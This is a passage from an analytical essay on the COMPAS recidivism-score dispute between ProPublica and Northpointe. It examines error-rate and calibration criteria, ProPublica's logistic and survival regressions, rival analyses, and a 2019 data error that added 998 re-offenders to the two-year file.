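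The headline treats unequal error rates as bias, which was the point in dispute. The researchers had proved that such rates were inevitable under predictive parity, but no theorem settles whether they amount to bias. The result also weakens the original accusation in one respect, because if every equally predictive score would show a gap of this kind, finding one in COMPAS is little evidence that COMPAS is worse than the alternatives.

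The article also made the remedy sound as if it had few drawbacks. Chouldechova had reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races, and the predictive value stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for black defendants. ProPublica did not mention that the remedy would miss more re-offenders. In Northpointe's tables, the higher cut point that brings error rates for black defendants close to those for white defendants flags 51 percent of black re-offenders instead of 72 percent. The remedy also requires a different cut point for each race, as Chouldechova told ProPublica: "You would have to treat people differently."

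### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The strongest argument against ProPublica's measure is that its denominator depends on who is arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*, pointed out that a county could lower the false positive rate for black defendants by arresting more low-risk black people. Suppose Broward had arrested 1,000 more black people, who all scored Low and were never charged again. The false positive rate for black defendants would drop from 45 to 29 percent, but the 805 people wrongly flagged would not benefit and the other 1,000 would be somewhat harmed. One of Northpointe's figures has the same weakness, since the negative predictive value for black defendants would rise from 65 to 79 percent.

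*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by the same two authors, attributes the problem to what economists call infra-marginality. Testing whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard requires looking at people near the threshold. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. Even under a single standard, they therefore differ between groups whenever the spread of risk differs.

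*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) recounts a further argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden that a fair predictor need not satisfy most of the statistical criteria in use. In his example, each person in two rooms flips a coin whose chance of heads is known exactly, and the predictor says "heads" whenever that chance is above one half. In the first room, ten coins have a 90 percent chance of heads and ten have a 10 percent chance. In the second, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. Half the flips in each room should come up heads, so the base rates are equal, but the expected false positive rate is 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. Nobody could have predicted more fairly. The predictive values also differ, at 90 and 60 percent, so the example counts against Northpointe's predictive parity as well as equal error rates, and calibration is the only criterion it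 does not count against.

Hertweck and her co-authors reply that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins and call for different constraints. That seems right, since people have a stake in the outcome and counties decide how heavily to police them. But the coin example still shows that unequal error rates can arise without anyone being treated unfairly.

Chouldechova put ProPublica's appeal to the defendant's position in mathematical terms. Suppose a higher-risk label brings a heavier penalty than a low-risk label. Among people who do not re-offend, the average difference in penalty between the races is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk label meant 60 days in jail and a low-risk label meant none, black defendants who did not re-offend would serve about 13 days more on average than white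 defendants who did not. She also applied hypothetical sentencing rules, modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward scores. Black defendants got longer average sentences than white defendants among both re-offenders and non-re-offenders, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell.

This establishes a harm if the label leads to a penalty. If a high score brings treatment or support instead, the same gap could be an advantage. In the first version of her paper, Chouldechova (2016) concluded that balancing error rates is desirable for some uses even if it introduces predictive bias. She warned, however, that error rates balanced overall may still differ within subgroups, such as defendants with few prior arrests.

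Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers probably the best defense of looking at errors at all. It compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and argues that unequal ratios are not in themselves unfair but give important reasons to suspect unfairness. In Broward, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 1.5 black defendants for every black re-offender it missed, and about 0.8 white defendants for every white re-offender it missed. This raises the question of why the county should accept more false alarms per missed re-offender for one race. Part of the answer is again the base rate, because the ratios would have been about 1.8 and 0.7 if each label had meant the same risk of re-offending for both races. The figures support Hellman's modest conclusion but not a stronger one, so the disparity is a reason to investigate the score, the arrests behind it and how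 courts use it.

Calibration also has problems, because everyone belongs to more than one group. Among defendants rated High, ProPublica estimated that 61 percent of men but only 48 percent of women re-offended within two years. A judge who assumes that "High" means the same risk for everyone is therefore mistaken about women, whatever the figures for race. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports statistically significant differences in predictive value between black and white defendants, concentrated among younger black men, whose higher-risk labels proved correct more often than those of white defendants. The choice of cut point also matters. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), a cut chosen for accuracy gives predictive values of 66 percent for white and 68 percent for black defendants, even though the underlying scores are treated as meaning the same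 for both. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether fairness requires calibration, arguing that nobody thinks a hiring process is unfair merely because it lacks calibration.

Ten years on, the usual verdict is that both sides were right about different things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and Stanford MS&E 125's course text, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, both say this. Specialists have leaned toward Northpointe on the narrower question of what counts as bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Megan Stevenson's 2018 observation that most other researchers do not measure racial bias by false positive rates. Popular accounts have leaned toward ProPublica. *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026), a blog post from the tenth anniversary month, opens with ProPublica's comparison.

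In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks the academic debate had little effect on public perception because the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves". He considers equal error rates meaningful only as a diagnostic that may point to discrimination in the wider system, never as a constraint that a score must satisfy. He also asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have been jailing people for what they might do, based on a score that defendants could hardly understand or challenge.

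## The regression models and the faults in the data

ProPublica based its accusation on regression models as well as error rates. It used one model to estimate that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, other things being equal. From a second model, which followed defendants over time, ProPublica concluded that the score works differently for each race. Northpointe objected to how ProPublica built and interpreted these models, and three criminal justice researchers soon ran their own test and found no bias.

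### Where the 45 percent comes from

The first model is a logistic regression, which estimates how much each trait multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other traits stay the same. The outcome here is a score of 5 or more. ProPublica fitted the model to 6,172 defendants, and D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a tutorial, reruns it and gets the same fit statistic. These are the main coefficients:

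| Trait | Coefficient | Multiplies the odds of a higher score by |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white | 0.477 | 1.61 |
| Under 25 rather than 25 to 45 | 1.308 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 rather than 25 to 45 | −1.356 | 0.26 |
| Each prior offense | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Re-offended within two years | 0.686 | 1.99 |

The odds of a higher score were 61 percent higher for a black defendant than for a white defendant with the same values on everything else in the model. ProPublica got from 61 percent to 45 by converting odds into chances, which requires a starting chance. It used that of the model's reference defendant, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors and a felony charge who did not re-offend.

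1. The model's constant is −1.526, so the reference defendant's odds of a higher score are e^−1.526, or 0.217. That is a chance of 17.9 percent.
2. For a black man who is otherwise identical, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.35. That is a chance of 25.9 percent.
3. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, hence "45 percent more likely".

The relative risk is OR / (1 − p + p × OR), where p is the reference chance and OR is the odds ratio. Larson used the same formula in code he posted in 2018. The formula also reproduces ProPublica's figure of 77 percent for the violence score, where the reference chance is about 10 percent.

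The odds ratio of 1.61 applies to everyone in the model, but the 45 percent figure applies only to the reference defendant. For a 22-year-old man with two priors and a felony charge who later re-offended, the model gives a 73 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and 82 percent if he is black, a relative increase of only 11 percent. Northpointe alleged that ProPublica had "miscalculated and misinterpreted" the relative risks. ProPublica's calculation was correct, since the published coefficients do give 45 percent for the reference defendant. The charge of misinterpretation is fair, because ProPublica presented the figure as true of black defendants in general. ProPublica's technical response quoted the allegation but didn't address it.

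### Predicting the score from what happened later

Northpointe's larger objection was that ProPublica had run a "reverse" regression, using re-offending to predict the risk score when the score is meant to predict re-offending. Flores and colleagues made the same complaint, writing that ProPublica seemed to have its "independent and dependent variables confused".

ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to the score once other factors were held constant, not trying to predict who would re-offend. That is a sensible question, and making the score the outcome is the natural way to study it. The problem is using later re-offending as a stand-in for risk. Re-offending is only a rough sign of how risky a person was, so adjusting for it removes only part of a real difference in risk between groups.

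For example, suppose everyone is either risky, with a 70 percent chance of re-offending, or safe, with a 30 percent chance. Half of group A and a quarter of group B are risky. A perfect score ignores race and labels every risky person higher risk and every safe person low risk.

| Share labelled higher risk | Group A | Group B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not re-offend | 30% | 12.5% | 3 |
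| Of those who re-offended | 70% | 44% | 3 |

In a logistic regression that adjusts for re-offending, members of group A would have three times the odds of a higher score. Yet equally risky people get the same score regardless of group, and in both groups 70 percent of those labeled higher risk re-offend.

The Broward records show a similar pattern. In the counts that Flores and colleagues published for 5,278 black and white defendants, the unadjusted odds of a higher score were 2.75 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio was 2.60 among people who did not re-offend and 2.48 among those who did, so adjusting for later re-offending lowers it very little. Most of the fall to 1.61 must come from the other controls, such as age and prior offenses.

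Northpointe added that re-offending is measured with error, which the technical response did not address. Random error, such as a failed match between records, makes re-offending an even weaker proxy for risk, so the model attributes more of the gap to race. But the error may not be random. If police charged black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the data would overstate their re-offending and the model would understate the gap. Measurement error therefore makes the coefficient harder to interpret but does not show that it is too high.

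### What the model leaves out

COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, so the remaining odds ratio of 1.61 has to reflect something else that differs between the groups. Much of what goes into the score is missing from the data. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked how many of the questionnaire items behind each part of the score they could compute from ProPublica's records, supplemented with probation data from the county clerk:

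| Part of the score | Items available | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |
| Vocational and educational | 0 of 12 | Both scores |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence score |

The race coefficient may therefore reflect answers about work, schooling and drugs. Someone who thinks courts should not hold unemployment against a defendant would still object to the score, whether or not unemployment predicts re-offending. But that is a different objection from the one a reader would take from "45 percent more likely", and the regression can't be used to separate the two.

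Age causes a further problem. Rudin and colleagues plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record and the least risky answers. If the score depended on age in a straight line, as Northpointe's documentation indicated, these minimum scores would also form a straight line. Instead, they fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve, Rudin and colleagues found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. They concluded that ProPublica's result was invalid because it assumed a straight line.

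That last step is slightly inaccurate, because ProPublica's published model sorts people into three age bands and does not assume a straight-line relationship with age. But the bands are wide, and within the middle one a man of 26 will get a higher raw score than a man of 40 with the same record. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average, some of the effect of age would appear in the model as an effect of race. The reconstruction is also limited, because Rudin and colleagues fitted the curve for the general score to 100 people, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify it.

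### The survival model

ProPublica's other model is a Cox regression, a standard method in medicine for studying the time until an event. It estimates the hazard, which here is the rate of re-offending among people who have not yet re-offended. ProPublica counted time from the date of the score and left out time in jail or prison. Northpointe had used the same method in its own validation study, and both sides cited the results of ProPublica's model.

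Setting the hazard for white defendants in the Low band at 1, ProPublica's coefficients give these figures:

| Band | White | Black | Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

ProPublica compared how much the re-offending rate rose from the Low band to the High band within each race. White defendants in the High band re-offended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants in the Low band. Measured against that same Low-band white rate, black defendants re-offended at 1.32 times the rate in the Low band and 3.95 times in the High band, a 2.99-fold rise. ProPublica concluded that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups". Northpointe compared black and white defendants in the same band. Black defendants re-offended at a higher rate in every band, so the score did not exaggerate their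 risk relative to that of white defendants.

Both comparisons are correct and use the same six numbers. The rise is smaller for black defendants because they start higher in the Low band, at 1.32. If black defendants in that band had re-offended at the white rate, the rise would have been 3.95, steeper than for white defendants. ProPublica's finding therefore reflects what the predictive values also show, that the Low label was lenient toward black defendants.

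The statistical evidence for a difference is also weak. The p-values were 0.0574 for the High band and 0.0578 for the Medium band, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. ProPublica called the first "almost statistically significant" and drew its conclusion anyway. Flores and colleagues called this "data torturing" and argued that with over 10,000 defendants the threshold should have been 0.001. They were right that ProPublica overstated the result, although a p-value of 0.057 doesn't prove that the races are alike. For the violence score, ProPublica reported no significant difference.

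In its technical response, ProPublica objected that Northpointe had compared the races "without correcting for other factors". When ProPublica corrected for age, gender and prior crimes, it found that black defendants with higher scores were "less risky than comparable white defendants". Larson described this analysis in August 2016 as a Cox model that "confirms our findings". The technical response does not report hazard ratios.

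If the result is right, the reversal has to come from the added controls, because black defendants with High scores re-offended slightly more than white defendants with High scores. Presumably the black defendants were younger or had longer records than white defendants with the same score, and these traits predicted re-offending beyond what the score had captured. That would be a valid criticism of how COMPAS weighs age and prior crimes, but it would not show that a high score overstates the risk of the black defendants who get one. Their risk depends on how often they re-offend with the ages and records they actually have.

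### The test by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Flores and colleagues ran the regression in the usual direction, predicting re-offending from the score. None of them worked for Northpointe, and they wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS. They were not neutral about risk assessment in general, since they feared that ProPublica's story would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment. They took their test for bias from educational and psychological testing, where a test is considered biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups.

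They built the model in steps. With only age, sex and race included, black defendants' odds of re-offending were 1.45 times those of white defendants. (The match with ProPublica's 45 percent is a coincidence.) When they added the COMPAS score, the odds ratio for race fell to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. Each extra point on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of re-offending by 1.30. They then let the effect of the score vary by race, and the term for that difference was 0.99, also not significant. So a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both races.

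For violent offenses, the odds ratio for race was 1.24 with the score included. They called this insignificant too, but the fit statistics in their table imply a p-value of about 0.02, which is insignificant only under a stricter threshold than the usual one. The direction again does not support ProPublica's case, since black defendants were arrested for violence somewhat more often than white defendants of the same age and sex with the same score. The study also does not refute ProPublica's extra Cox model, because it did not control for prior crimes.

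equivant cites the study on its website as refuting ProPublica. Angwin marked up a copy of it with ProPublica's comments, which a 2019 course on the ethics and governance of AI included as *Pro Publica comments on “False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses”*.

The two kinds of regression differ in the same way as error rates and predictive values. ProPublica's logistic model holds the outcome fixed, as a false positive rate does, and measures how scores differ by race. Flores and colleagues held the score fixed, as a predictive value does, and measured how re-offending differed by race. In the invented example above, the first regression finds a large effect of race and the second finds none, although both use the same people and the same perfect score. More controls or a larger sample would not make their results agree.

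### Complaints about the samples

Several of the remaining objections concerned the data, and most were minor. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had used different samples with different results. ProPublica called this "correct but misleading". Researchers normally choose a sample to suit the method. The logistic model needed two full years of records and details of the charge for each person, whereas the Cox model allows for shorter follow-up and could include 10,314 people.

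Northpointe also found overlapping time intervals in the survival data, where a person's second period began before the first had ended. ProPublica conceded the mistake, which affected four of the 10,985 defendants with a violence score, and said that removing them would not change the outcome.

Critics raised two objections about the defendants' legal status. Northpointe said it was unclear whether the people in the sample were awaiting trial when they were scored, and ProPublica answered that the county's data recorded this. Flores and colleagues accepted that they were pretrial defendants, but argued that the recidivism scales were designed for people on probation or parole and that using them on the wrong population was "sufficient grounds to discredit" the study. Broward County itself gave these scales to pretrial defendants, however, and an audit of the county's practice has to look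 at the people it scored. Flores and colleagues also ran their own test on the same pretrial defendants.

### The 998 extra re-offenders

In 2019 Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working in a personal capacity, found the most serious fault in the data, which none of these complaints had covered. He found it by plotting the dates on which defendants had received their scores. ProPublica's criminal records stopped at April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The two-year file should have excluded everyone scored after that date, but it included 998 of them, all of whom had re-offended.

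As *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* explains, ProPublica had kept a person if it could observe him for two years *or* if he re-offended within two years. Someone scored in September 2014 who stayed out of trouble dropped out of the file, while someone scored on the same day who was arrested a month later stayed in. The file ended up with 3,251 re-offenders instead of 2,253, which is 44 percent too many. Removing the extra 998 lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the figures for each race:

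| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates can't change, because they are calculated only from people who did not re-offend, and the mistake added none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra re-offenders had similar scores to the others. Of these 998, 62 percent had a higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the re-offenders who belonged in the file.

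Correcting ProPublica's mistake therefore leaves its central finding unchanged but alters the figures Northpointe prefers. The gap in positive predictive values widens from 4 points to 6, and the higher-risk label is still right more often for black defendants. The corrected figures also make COMPAS look less useful. Of the people labelled higher risk, 52 percent went on to re-offend, not 61 percent. For white defendants, the label was wrong slightly more often than right.

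The faulty data does distort ProPublica's comparison of the share of defendants flagged with the share who re-offended. ProPublica reported that the score flagged too few white defendants, but in the corrected data it flags about 32 percent of them and 30 percent re-offended. The excess for black defendants grows, with about 57 percent flagged and 43 percent re-offending.

Northpointe's statisticians searched these files for errors but missed this one. Flores and colleagues missed it too, so their re-offending rates are too high. The error didn't affect the Cox model because that model included everyone and accounted for how long each person was followed. Rudin and colleagues rebuilt their data from ProPublica's original database and may have avoided the mistake, though they didn't identify it. According to Barenstein, the faulty file had by then become perhaps the most widely used dataset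 in research on algorithmic fairness.
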